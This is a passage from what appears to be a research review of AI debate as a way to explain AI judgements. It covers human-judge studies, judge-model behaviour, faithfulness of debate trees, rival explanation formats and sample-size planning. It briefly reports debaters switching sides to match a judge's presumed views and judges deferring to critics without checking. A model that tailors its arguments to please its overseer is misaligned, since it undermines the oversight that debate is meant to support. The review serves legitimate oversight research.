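A consultant who is wrong half the time is a much less reliable adviser than most AI systems people would choose to use. The COVID-19 results show how much this matters. According to the counts that Rahman and colleagues report, judges ended with the right answer in 84% of sessions when the consultant argued for it, and in 37% when the consultant argued against it. If people responded in the same way to an adviser that was right with probability p, their accuracy would be

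0.84p + 0.37(1 − p)

This gives the 60% in the table at p = 0.5, 70% at p = 0.7 (the same as debate), and 79% at p = 0.9. So a single adviser that was right 90% of the time could make people more accurate than these debates did, though people might trust it more or less than they trusted the consultant.

Comparing debate with consultancy is a good test of whether debate protects people from an adviser they have no reason to trust, but it does not show that debate is better than an ordinary explanation from an AI that is usually right.

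Debate also differs from consultancy in that the judge hears both sides and the sides answer each other. Double consultancy helps to separate the effects of these two differences by giving the judge a consultant for each answer, with no exchange between the consultants. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human biases in the supervision of AI, notes that the researchers who introduced double consultancy found it was their strongest baseline. The human experiments by Michael, Khan, Rahman and their colleagues did not include it. If hearing both sides provides most of the benefit, a short list of reasons for and against could work as well as a debate tree with several levels of replies.

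### A study with 507 people

The October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is closer to how someone might encounter a debate used as an explanation. Each participant who read a debate read only one, as a short, finished transcript. The study had 507 participants in five conditions: consultancy, two versions of debate, and two versions in which people also discussed the debate with others.

The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. For each topic, Carro and colleagues wrote ten pairs, each with one true statement and one false one. In one pair, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The false one is that the government only funded exploratory research and lost interest when supersonic travel proved unviable. They took the true statements from reliable sources,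 but no specialists checked them.

Participants first chose between two general statements about the topic, such as that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used these answers to keep the numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between the two specific statements, gave a confidence score from 0 to 100, read the debate and answered again.

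Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. They wrote simultaneously in each of three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn, and had no hidden source to quote. In the supersonic debate, one side pointed to Concorde's commercial flights, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that doesn't exist. Participants had agreed not to look anything up, so those who had never heard of Concorde had to decide which debater to believe.

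The share of people with the right answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read an AI debate. The increase was statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for the number of tests). In consultancy, where people could question a single AI, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

Accuracy rose most among people with the wrong general belief, from 20.0% to 44.4%, but they were still wrong more often than right. Among those with the right general belief, it rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was statistically significant on its own.

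Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different point within the same topic. After the supersonic debate, for example, they might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing. The sample was too small to establish whether readers had learned something they could apply elsewhere.

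### Confidence and voting

Readers who felt sure after a debate were right more often. In the main debate condition and the discussion conditions combined, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 74.0% of answers given with a confidence of at least 75. Khan and colleagues found the same pattern, with higher accuracy. Keeping only answers with at least 75% confidence left 65% of the questions, and judges were right on 94% of those.

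Confidence can also rise without any gain in accuracy, so a user who feels more certain after reading an explanation may have learned nothing useful. In Carro and colleagues' consultancy condition, average confidence rose from 57 to 73, although slightly fewer people were right at the end. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

Carro and colleagues took people who had read the same debate separately, combined their answers in groups of three, and counted the majority answer as the group's decision. The majority was right in 43.1% of the 72 groups before the debate and in 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident votes raised the final figure to 65.3%.

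Discussion did not help in the same way. People who talked for three to ten minutes after reading were right 63.0% of the time before talking and 62.2% after, but became more confident. A team using a debate tree for an important comparison might do better to vote before discussing it, though this extrapolates from groups that read transcripts about facts.

Researchers could test debate trees more cheaply if AI models could stand in for human readers, but the evidence so far suggests they can't. In Carro and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read debates, whereas Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a decline that could have been chance. Rahman and colleagues had an AI model judge the same debates as their human participants. Its answers matched theirs only 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random answers.

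### Did debate beat consultancy in the 2026 study?

Accuracy improved significantly after debate and did not improve after consultancy, but this does not prove that debate is better. The two groups' accuracy already differed by about 10 points before they read anything. Debate readers had more wrong answers to correct, and even random second guesses would have brought their accuracy closer to 50%.

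Carro and colleagues' results are detailed enough for a direct comparison. People in the two discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before talking to anyone, so the middle column of the table adds them to the main debate group for a larger sample.

| | Main debate group | Everyone who read and answered alone | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 38 of 92 (41%) | 157 of 324 (48%) | 41 of 80 (51%) |
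| Right after | 53 of 92 (58%) | 190 of 324 (59%) | 39 of 80 (49%) |
| Wrong at first, then right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 of 167 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Right at first, then wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 25 of 157 (16%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

The main debate group ended at 58% accuracy and the consultancy group at 49%, which is not a significant difference (p ≈ 0.29 in Fisher's exact test). The debate group improved more than the consultancy group (p ≈ 0.03), but this p-value isn't corrected for multiple tests, and the debate group's low starting accuracy favors it in this comparison. With the larger sample, debate readers improved by 10 points instead of 16, and the difference in improvement is no longer significant (p ≈ 0.10).

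The larger sample strengthens the evidence that people judge more accurately after reading a debate, since 58 people corrected a wrong answer and 25 abandoned a right one. It is still uncertain whether they end up more accurate than people who consult a single AI.

The last two rows of the table are more informative than the overall accuracies because they compare people who started with the same kind of answer. Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate did. But people who were right at first were much more likely to abandon their answer after consultancy than after debate, and this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001 for the main debate group). The comparison was not planned in advance, but the result agrees with the COVID-19 experiment, where mainstream judges also abandoned far more right answers in consultancy.

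So an opponent may help mainly by stopping people from being talked out of a correct view. It is less clear that the opponent caused the difference here, because people in consultancy talked with the AI while debate readers received a finished text, and the two formats may have affected them differently.

### Questions with a right answer

Every question in these experiments had an answer that the researchers could mark as correct. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if everyone who had read the story without a time limit chose the same answer and considered it unambiguous. Carro and colleagues excluded subjective questions. They point out that a debate might change people's minds about such questions without improving their judgement, and that studying them would require different measures.

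Many similarity judgements have no agreed answer, so a rise in accuracy might only mean that readers had moved towards the majority's taste. Even for the story questions in Michael and colleagues' experiment, debaters rated the supposedly correct answer as completely ambiguous or arguable about 10% of the time. But the judges still had a definite task, which was to pick the answer that the question's author had marked as correct.

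Michael and colleagues argue that an AI answering real users would have to resolve such ambiguity differently, by considering the person's situation, values and reasons for asking. Someone collecting stories about lost luggage could sensibly choose story A as closer to Anna's. If a debater persuaded them that only the course of events matters, they would switch to B, which matches the reference answer but is less useful to them. Michael and colleagues warn of a more serious case, in which debaters manipulate a judge into accepting a framing that goes against the judge's own interests. They suggest letting debaters gather information from the judge before committing to an answer. A system building a debate tree about similarity could ask what the comparison is for before it writes the first argument.

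## Does a debate tree show the AI's real reasons?

The answer depends on how the tree and the verdict are connected. There are three possibilities:

- The AI answers first, and debaters then write a tree about its answer.
- A judge model reads a debate and then decides.
- A formula computes the verdict from the arguments and their scores.

A tree about Anna's purse could look the same in all three cases, so readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

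### When the AI answers first

Suppose an AI picks story B, and two debaters then argue about that choice. They receive the three stories and the answer, but nothing about how the AI reached it. One AI might pick B because somebody else returns the lost item, and another because the word "returns" appears in the text. The debaters would see the same material in both cases, so they would have no basis for writing different trees. A reader can use the tree to judge how well the answer can be defended, but not to learn why the AI gave it.

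Using the same model to answer and to debate does not solve this. The model may well mention its real reason, especially if it is obvious, but the reader can't tell whether it has. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) cites earlier research showing that a model's explanation may not reveal what influenced its response. A better check is to change the stories. If replacing "returns" with "hands back" makes the AI switch to story A, the tree is missing something important.

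### When a judge model reads the debate

If a judge model reads the debate before deciding, the arguments can at least influence the verdict. But the judge also reads the stories and may favour one of them before the debate starts. One way to measure the debate's influence is to remove part of it and see whether the verdict changes.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) did this with programming and logic problems. One model proposed a solution, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the three model pairings where debate helped, removing the rebuttals left the judge's verdict unchanged in 94–99% of cases. If a judge of story similarity behaved the same way, a reader who saw the reply about surface details in the purse tree would naturally assume that it had affected the verdict, when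 it had not.

Some judges also often stopped checking the solution once a critic was involved. When one judge reached a correct verdict, it had checked the solution in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues describe such judges as summarising the critic's view instead of testing it.

The verdict can also depend on things a tree doesn't show. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, had four models debate 145 moral and other subjective questions in front of a model judge. When the debaters took turns, the judge favoured the second speaker in all but one of the pairings. It also tended to choose the same side of a question regardless of who was debating, with about 85% agreement across repeated debates. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's existing views played a large part, though one side may have had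 better arguments.

An objection may have little effect on the verdict even when the judge itself wrote it down. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes judge models that often took a side on mixed evidence although they were allowed not to. In one test, the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Most of the time, they listed counterevidence and then ruled against it, although two open-weight judges did so in fewer than half of their cases (27 of 58 and 13 of 37). A judge may have good grounds for rejecting an objection, but a tree that includes only the objection doesn't show them.

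*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on AI in legal decisions, argues that a good judge responds to the parties' arguments without letting them determine the outcome. Such a judge contributes something of its own, so the debate cannot fully explain its verdict.

### When a formula computes the verdict

A formula removes the uncertainty about whether the arguments mattered. Freedman and colleagues describe their 2026 system's verdicts as "faithful, by construction" to the arguments and scores. This guarantee covers only the last step, since the scores themselves remain unexplained. Freedman and colleagues showed how much the scores matter by keeping the arguments the same and changing only how they were scored. On 750 claims that were true, false or uncertain, the verdicts were right:

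- 55.5% of the time when every argument scored 0.5
- 58.5% of the time when the language model Qwen3-8B gave the scores
- 67.7% of the time with the best of the models trained to give scores.

The same arguments therefore led to different verdicts, each faithful to its own tree, and the differences came entirely from unexplained numbers.

A score that produces the right verdict may also be a poor measure of an argument's quality. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality, then checked whether the scoring models ranked them in the same order. The rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.88 for the untrained model but 0.71 for the trained model with the most accurate verdicts. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the correlation to 0.92. It also lowered verdict accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%, but barely changed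 accuracy on a second dataset.

Wording affects the scores too. When the untrained model scored several paraphrases of the same argument, the scores had a variance of 0.013, or a typical spread of about 0.11. Suppose a paraphrase lowered the supporter in the purse tree from 0.70 to 0.59. The claim would fall from 0.70 to 0.645, below the two-thirds this system requires for "true", and the verdict would change from B to "uncertain".

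The scores could even come from an opinion the model already had. A model that favours B may give higher scores to arguments for B, and the formula would then turn that preference into a verdict. The tree would accurately show the calculation but not where the preference came from.

Readers may also disagree with the scores. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators and four models assess the arguments in 51 debates. The criteria included whether the reasons were relevant and how convincing the argument was. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement with one another was 0.86. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from 0 to 0.6 and averaged 0.3 at most.

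The models' choice of winner matched their own scores for the arguments only 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people. People called 24% of the debates draws, while no model called more than 4% draws. A model that rarely declares a draw could be bad at judging close similarity comparisons. However, people agreed only moderately about who had won (0.41), so the models had no clear standard to match.

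De Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the debates. A safer, narrower conclusion is that these models' scores were a poor substitute for people's. The sample was small, and newer models may do better.

### Debaters argue for the side they are given

In most debate systems, a debater argues for its assigned answer whether or not the same model would give that answer when asked directly. For example, the debater for story A argues for A even if the model would always choose B. A confident argument in a tree is therefore not evidence that the AI was inclined to choose that answer.

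Carro and colleagues examined what difference it makes which side a model is assigned to argue. They first asked each of the four models every question five times, and took the model's most common answer as the one it favoured. They kept only the questions where rewording did not change any model's answer. The models then debated both for and against their favoured answers.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended the answer they favoured. But when GPT-5 compared each model's arguments for the two sides, it usually rated those against the favoured answer as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also tended to contain more evidence and examples.

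Carro and colleagues suggest a comparison with human lying, which takes effort and often produces longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far this applies to AI. The judge may also have shared many of the debaters' preferences, in which case it would have chosen the favoured answers more often even when the arguments for them were worse. The experiment cannot settle this, because all the judges were models and the questions had no correct answers.

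Either way, a reader could easily misjudge the AI's view by relying on the quality of the writing. In the purse tree, the case for A might be better written even if the AI favours B.

Letting debaters choose their own sides would not always help. When Carro and colleagues described a judge with opposing views, the models often switched to the side the judge would prefer, but they rarely switched without that description. A system could therefore ask each model for its own answer before telling it anything about the reader, and display that answer next to the model's assigned side.

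The tone of a debate is also a poor guide to how divided the models are. Qian had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions, telling them at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. The models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of friendly replies but only 10–19% of hostile ones. Yet they chose the same answer at the start and end of a chain of replies more than 90% of the time. A long, heated branch may reflect the instructions more than how close the decision was.

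### Looking for a debate inside the model

Researchers can look for conflicting signals inside a model instead of asking it for arguments. Chen, Yin and Toni (2025) did this in *Latent Debate* for statements that a model had to classify as true or false. A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token (a word or part of a word) has a hidden state, a list of numbers that the next layer uses.

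The method builds a graph from these hidden states:

1. It takes the last five or six tokens of the prompt, which come after the model has read the statement.
2. At every layer except the last, it estimates whether each token's hidden state points towards the word "True" or "False". This gives a signal from −1 (false) to 1 (true), which it weights by the token's importance.
3. It links the tokens in each layer from left to right, and links the final token of each layer to the final token of the next. Two linked signals with the same sign support each other, and signals with opposite signs attack.
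4. It combines the signals along these links. The sign of the last one is the predicted answer.

If a node starts with the signal τ and the signals reaching it add up to E, its final strength is

tanh(E) + τ(1 − tanh(|E|))

The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1. For example, a node that starts at 0.5 and receives signals of 0.60 and −0.35 has E = 0.25 and ends at about 0.62.

The result is a surrogate, a simpler system that imitates the original model. Chen and colleagues tested how often the surrogate's answer matched the model's on six datasets of 500 items each. They also report a much simpler baseline that uses only the final token's signal from the last layer in the graph.

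| Model | Latent Debate | Final signal alone |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 83.6% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 92.4% | 97.2% |
| Llama-13B | 96.6% | 95.4% |

Latent Debate matched the models' answers well, but the single signal did better for two of the three models. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not significantly better than simpler ones at this. Matching answers is also weak evidence that the reasons match, since a surrogate can give the same answers as a model without working in the same way.

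A reader would not learn much about Anna's purse from the graph either. Its "arguments" are signals at particular tokens and layers, and none of them corresponds to a reason such as "somebody else returns the lost item". The method would also need a true-or-false version of the question, such as "B is closer to Anna's story".

The graph may be more useful as a warning that an answer could be wrong. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on features of the graph to detect false answers, and on average it matched the best existing method they tested. Disagreement in the middle layers was the most informative feature. A debate tree in words could include a warning based on these signals, although nobody appears to have tried this for similarity judgements.

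### When a convincing debate is wrong

An unfaithful tree might do little harm if readers could spot a wrong verdict anyway. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a fact-checking system called ED2D. Two teams of GPT-4o agents use evidence from Wikipedia to argue over whether a news claim is true or fake. A panel of judge models then scores the debate under rules that prevent a tie. ED2D correctly judged 77.9% of 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had assessed.

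In the experiment, 200 participants each judged ten true and ten false claims. Half the participants saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and half saw claims it had misjudged. Within each half, groups of 25 saw the claims alone, with ED2D's verdict and full debate transcript, with the Snopes article, or with both. The table averages the results for true and false claims.

| Participants' accuracy | Claim alone | ED2D | Snopes | Both |
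|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED2D was right | 65.5% | 80.8% | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| ED2D was wrong | 64.2% | 47.0% | 82.0% | 71.8% |

When ED2D was wrong, its explanation lowered readers' accuracy by 17 percentage points, slightly more than the 15 points it added when it was right. Wrong explanations lowered accuracy even when readers also had the correct Snopes article. Every transcript included a team arguing for the right answer, but that was not enough to protect readers.

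If we weight the two groups by how often ED2D was right and wrong, its readers would be right about 73% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw only the claims. If they had always accepted its verdict, they would have been right 78% of the time. The 73% is a rough estimate, because each participant saw only correct verdicts or only wrong ones, and people might behave differently with a mixture.

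Han and colleagues did not test the verdict without the transcript, so the damage may have come from the verdict, the arguments or both. They found that people who had read correct debates later judged ten new claims more accurately without help (75.9%, versus 66.9% for people who had seen no explanations). They did not report the same test for people who had read misleading debates.

Telling people that an AI is involved may make them more cautious. De Wynter and Yuan played recordings of debates to 15 listeners in three groups. The group that did not know about the AI reported changing position 62% of the time, compared with about 34% in the groups that had been told. But in Han and colleagues' study, the wrong verdicts misled participants even though the researchers had warned them that some explanations might be AI-generated and unreliable, and had offered bonuses for accuracy.

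ED2D presents its debates as transcripts. A tree might make an unanswered objection easier to find, but it could also make a wrong verdict look more carefully reasoned. Similarity judgements are also harder to check, because readers often have no equivalent of Snopes to consult.

### Is a good argument enough?

*The Argument is the Explanation* (Cakar and Kristensson, 2026) argues that an explanation need not describe what happened inside the AI. Nobody can observe the neural processes behind a person's decision either. Society relies on people to give arguments that others can check, and the paper proposes applying the same standard to AI.

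Cakar and Kristensson demonstrate the idea with a team of AI agents that writes risk assessments. One model extracts the claims from the text, and another labels the links between them as support, attack or neither. The user can add a list of facts, and the system flags claims that contradict them. It found contradictions that the researchers had planted, but they did not test whether it helped users find unexpected errors. In a separate test, the link-labelling model recognised only about 70% of attacks, so a claim without a flag may still be false.

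The argument works best when the reader mainly wants to know whether the answer is right and can check the reasons without trusting the AI. For example, a reader can check a claim that two research papers use the same kind of data by looking at both papers. If that claim is true and enough to justify the AI's answer, it doesn't matter much whether it caused the answer.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges were more accurate when they based their decisions on physical or other concrete evidence. The sample was small, and some stories were easier to judge than others.

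Similarity judgements are only partly of this kind, because nothing in the stories determines which resemblance matters most. If the user has already said that the course of events should count most, they can check whether the argument gives it the most weight. Without such a standard, they can decide whether they agree with the weighting, but their agreement does not make it correct.

The argument is much weaker when people need to know how the AI will behave in other cases. An employer can give a sound reason for rejecting one applicant and still be biased, and the bias may become clear only from many decisions. Similarly, someone choosing one story for an anthology could reasonably accept B because the tree makes a good case for it, but someone using the same AI to sort ten thousand stories would need to know that it was looking for the word "returns".

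## How can debate trees be compared fairly with other explanations?

Someone who wants to know why an AI picked one story over another could read a debate tree, but a short paragraph or three scores might serve them just as well. To find out, researchers need to compare the tree with good versions of the alternatives and change one thing at a time.

### Four rivals to the debate tree

The table gives invented examples of four other explanation formats, applied to Anna's story and story B, in which Karen returns Alex's ring.

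| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Written rationale | Story B is closer because somebody else finds the lost item and returns it in both stories. In story A, Brian finds his own backpack. |
| Marked differences | purse / engagement ring; retraces her steps / searches for hours; Dan / Karen |
| Scores by aspect | Theme 0.8, course of action 0.7, outcome 0.9; overall 0.78 |
| Shared internal features | Lost belongings; failed searches; the word "returns" |

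A written rationale can be much better than this one, and a debate tree should have to beat a good one. In *PatentMind* (Yoo, Xu and Cao, 2025), four experts rated the similarity of 500 pairs of patents and wrote at least 100 words of reasons for each rating. A sample answer in the guidelines, about two image-processing patents, lists what the patents share, such as preprocessing techniques, and then what separates them, such as their core algorithms and their uses (medical diagnosis and autonomous driving). A rationale for story B could likewise acknowledge the lost bag in story A and explain why it counts for little.

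The method of explaining a judgement by marking differences comes from *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection* (Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser, 2026). The task is to find passages that play the same role in two sentences but differ in meaning. Given "It was restored in the 1980s" and "It was destroyed in the eighties", a correct answer marks the verbs but not the dates. On sentences that contained such differences, the best method, a prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.64 out of 1. Marking every word missing from the other sentence scored 0.54. Newer models may do better, but Lozano and colleagues warn against using any of their methods in practice yet. They worked with single sentences of about 11 words, so a system for stories would first have to match up the sentences.

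This format works badly for some similarity judgements. In the purse example, it marks the objects and names, which the SemEval annotators were supposed to give little weight, and leaves the returned item unmarked because it is the same in both stories. It would better explain why story A lost, since it could mark "Dan finds it" against "he finds it himself".

PatentMind, the system that Yoo and colleagues built, produces scores by aspect. A language model compares two patents on their technical features, their fields of application and the scope of their legal claims. It gives each aspect a score from 0 to 1 with a short reason, then picks weights for that particular pair, which add up to 1. The purse example applies the same method to SemEval's three aspects, with weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3:

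0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.78

Suppose story A scores 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 on three aspects, and 0.61 overall. Story B is at least as close on every aspect, so A cannot score higher overall under any weights. A reader can see this at a glance, which would be harder with a tree. But the scores alone do not show which events the stories share. The weights may also matter less than they seem to. PatentMind's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.90 when the weights were equal.

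The last format uses the model's internal activity. In *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024) ran company descriptions from annual reports through Llama 3.1 8B. They used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's internal activity into many separate features, only a few of which are active at once, then grouped companies with similar features. Monthly share returns had an average correlation of 0.36 within these groups, compared with 0.23 within official industry categories.

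To explain a group, Molinari and colleagues set one feature at a time to zero and measured how much the distances between the companies changed. This could expose an AI that relies on the word "returns", if the AI computes similarity from these features. However, the method explains groups, not pairs, and the features need labels before people can understand them. A language model wrote the labels and then used them to predict where each feature would be active. Its predictions were right 62% of the time for the average feature and 80% for the features that mattered in the most groups, compared with 51% for random labels. A reader could therefore easily be given a wrong label.

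None of these three projects tested whether the output helps readers. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research on a method related to marked differences, in which a system highlights the words that contributed to its answer. The highlights had little effect on people's ability to judge whether claims were true, but could lead them to rely on wrong advice.

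### What else changes along with the format

If readers do better with a seven-box debate tree than with the two-sentence rationale in the table, the tree itself might be the reason, but there are at least five other possible reasons.

A debate tree is longer than an ordinary rationale. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. For a fair comparison, the rationale should therefore be about as long as the tree. The extra words have to give further reasons, because padding would make the rationale worse.

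The debate tree also contains more facts, so a reader might do better only because one of its boxes mentions that Alex searched too. Putting the same arguments in every format would fix this, but it takes care because converting text can change its content. In a formative study, Wang and colleagues told a model to turn written reasoning into an argument map, dropping filler words and, if necessary, adding premises that the text only implied. People who read such a map could learn something that the text never states.

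*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that lay users were less likely to believe an AI's wrong answer when they were given both its merits and its demerits. To test the tree itself, researchers therefore have to give the other groups the tree's counterarguments as well.

The formats also look different. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 undergraduates checked an AI's solutions to maths problems. Each student saw ten solutions as plain text, interactive text, interactive pseudo-code or an interactive graph. Students judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly with the graph, 80.6% with interactive text and 73.5% with plain text. The differences between the three interactive formats were not significant. Unlike plain text, the interactive formats had a summary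 of the problem, colour-coded numbers and a layout that kept the problem in view. These extras could account for about 7 points of the graph's 12-point lead over plain text.

To make the comparison fairer, *Structsum Generation for Faster Text Comprehension* (2024) redrew colourful mind maps as plain trees before testing them. Readers' answers scored 97.7 out of 100 with the trees and 94.3 with text. But the questions came from the text, and the researchers dropped the 22% that readers had marked as unanswerable, which may have removed questions about details that the trees lacked.

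Researchers comparing a debate tree with a text explanation should put as much work into the text as into the graphic. *Give Text A Chance* (2024) argues that studies of visual formats should include a text-only version, and points out that good text is hard to write and that some people prefer text. Another useful control is a version that looks like a real explanation but contains no information. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses an experiment on spotting deceptive texts in which one group saw words highlighted at random. For a debate tree, the equivalent would be a tree with its arguments attached to the wrong parents.

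The root of a debate tree states the AI's verdict, so every format being compared should state the verdict in the same place, and one group should see only the verdict. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) included such a group in a study using logic questions from a law school admission test. Some people saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a rationale by a language model, a rationale by an expert, or the AI's probability for each option. The AI was right 60% of the time in every group, so differences in its accuracy could not favour any format.

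### Debate against a two-sided search

*Argumentative Experience* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is one of the more careful comparisons of an AI debate with a simpler way of presenting both sides. Its 40 participants, mostly university students, explored eight controversial topics, such as whether humans should colonise space. For four topics, they read a debate between characters played by GPT-4. For the other four, they used ArgumentSearch, a search engine that shows article excerpts for and against a proposal side by side. The debates were linear threads, so the study did not test debate trees.

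Shi and colleagues used an eye tracker to record how long and how often people looked at arguments against their own view. They expressed this as a share of all looking, adjusted for the number of characters on each side. A share above 0.5 means opposing arguments got more attention. They also measured belief change by multiplying how far people moved from their first position on a five-point scale by their average confidence. For example, someone who moved one point, with a confidence of 3 before and 4 after, would score 3.5.

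| Average | Two-sided search | Debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing share of looking time | 0.545 | 0.524 | 0.83 |
| Opposing share of looks | 0.547 | 0.526 | 0.83 |
| Belief change | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Shi and colleagues tested only whether debate did better, and it did not. They also report that debate partly offset the lower attention that bias-prone people gave to opposing views, but this pattern was not statistically significant either (p = 0.085 for looking time and 0.15 for the number of looks).

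In the study, the same people used both systems, in random order and with randomly assigned topics, and both systems presented both sides. But the systems still differed in more than format. People could choose the characters in the debate, and on average they picked about one more supporter of their view than opponents. The search results linked to research articles, while the debate had no sources. Participants found the articles more trustworthy but harder to read, so they may have looked at opposing excerpts for longer because the text was dense.

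Shi and colleagues also excluded cases where people had looked at only one side. This happened when someone picked characters from only one side of a debate, so the exclusion removed the debate system's worst failures. Belief change is also an ambiguous goal, since moving away from a first position is an improvement only if that position was wrong.

### The choice of measure can decide the winner

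In the maths experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which format was best for users depended on the measure. The graph got the highest satisfaction ratings, the pseudo-code was the most engaging, and interactive text was the format people most wanted for studying maths. Graph users were also the fastest, at 58 seconds per problem against 65 for plain text, but the difference was not significant.

Even accuracy can be a misleading measure. Nine of the ten solutions each student saw were wrong, so a student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, which is better than the average for any format. Students who were merely more suspicious would therefore seem better at spotting errors. Suspicion is less help in finding the faulty step, and on that task the graph's lead over plain text was larger (85.2% versus 66.1%).

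Asking people whether they understand an AI can also mislead. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict how a simulated AI would classify curves. A coloured overlay showed which part of the curve the AI had used, but for some groups it was partly in the wrong place. People with fully correct overlays predicted 69% of the AI's answers correctly, and 59% of these people agreed that they understood how it worked. People with overlays that were only 55% correct predicted 52.5% of the answers, barely better than guessing, but 37% of them agreed that they understood the AI.

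Prediction is also an imperfect test of understanding. Of the 23 people who predicted at least 80% of the answers with correct overlays, only 12 could describe the AI's rule. It is therefore worth asking people to both predict and explain the AI's answers.

Measures of reliance can give yet another result. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations seemed to increase reliance on an AI's predictions without a meaningful gain in accuracy. If these studies had measured only how often people agreed with the AI, the explanations would have looked successful in both. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), however, cites research in which explanations improved understanding but did not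 change reliance.

For close similarity judgements, the choice is narrower because some measures need an agreed answer.

| Measure | How a format can win | Does it need an agreed answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | By being pleasant or easy to read | No |
| Time | By being quick to read, perhaps because it omits things | No |
| Forward simulation | By teaching people how the AI chooses | No |
| Error detection | By making mistakes easy to find | Not for false statements about the stories |
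| Appropriate reliance | By helping people accept right answers and reject wrong ones | Yes |

Error detection is only a partial exception. Anyone can read story A to check whether a stranger returned Brian's backpack. But if the supposed error is giving the backpack too much weight, people can reasonably disagree about whether it is an error.

### How many people does a comparison need?

Suppose 10 people compare a debate tree with a paragraph and 7 prefer the tree. If people had no real preference, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would still happen about a third of the time:

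2 × (120 + 45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024 = 0.34

The numbers in brackets count the ways in which 7, 8, 9 or all 10 people could choose the tree. The 95% confidence interval for the share of all users who prefer trees is about 35% to 93%, so the result is compatible with a clear majority of users not preferring them.

Larger samples narrow this range. If 65% of users really prefer trees, a study needs about 85 people to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Differences in accuracy between two groups take more. If each person answers one question and the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with an average of p̄, the number of people per group is

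n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% requires about 350 participants per group. Most user studies of debate formats have had fewer than 50 participants in total.

Asking each person more questions helps detect differences between groups. Baer and colleagues gave everyone 20 test questions and calculated that 50 people per group could detect a difference of 8.6 percentage points, assuming a standard deviation of 17 points. The actual standard deviation among people with fully correct overlays was 24 points, because some learned the rule and others stayed near chance. One planned comparison found a difference of 6.6 points and was inconclusive. With a standard deviation of 24 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 90 people per group.

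Extra questions cannot fully replace extra people, however, because the answers still reflect the tastes of the few who gave them.

### A study that would isolate the tree

A better experiment could randomly assign people to one of five groups. Each group would see the same AI verdicts on the same story triples, with a different explanation:

- a debate tree
- the same arguments as a transcript
- the same arguments as well-written prose
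- a single model's rationale of equal length
- no explanation.

The transcript and the prose would have to state in words what each argument responds to. Otherwise, only the tree would contain this information, and researchers could not tell whether drawing the links helps. All the versions would use plain black text, with no sliders or colours.

The choice of AI matters as much as the choice of formats. The AI should use a formula to compute its verdicts from the scored arguments, so that the trees are not just defences written afterwards. The researchers could also give the AI a consistent fault, such as placing too much weight on what kind of object somebody loses. Its wrong verdicts would then follow a pattern that readers could discover. The model that writes the single rationale should receive the same arguments and scores, so that the rationale has the same chance as the trees to reveal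 the fault.

The experiment would have four stages:

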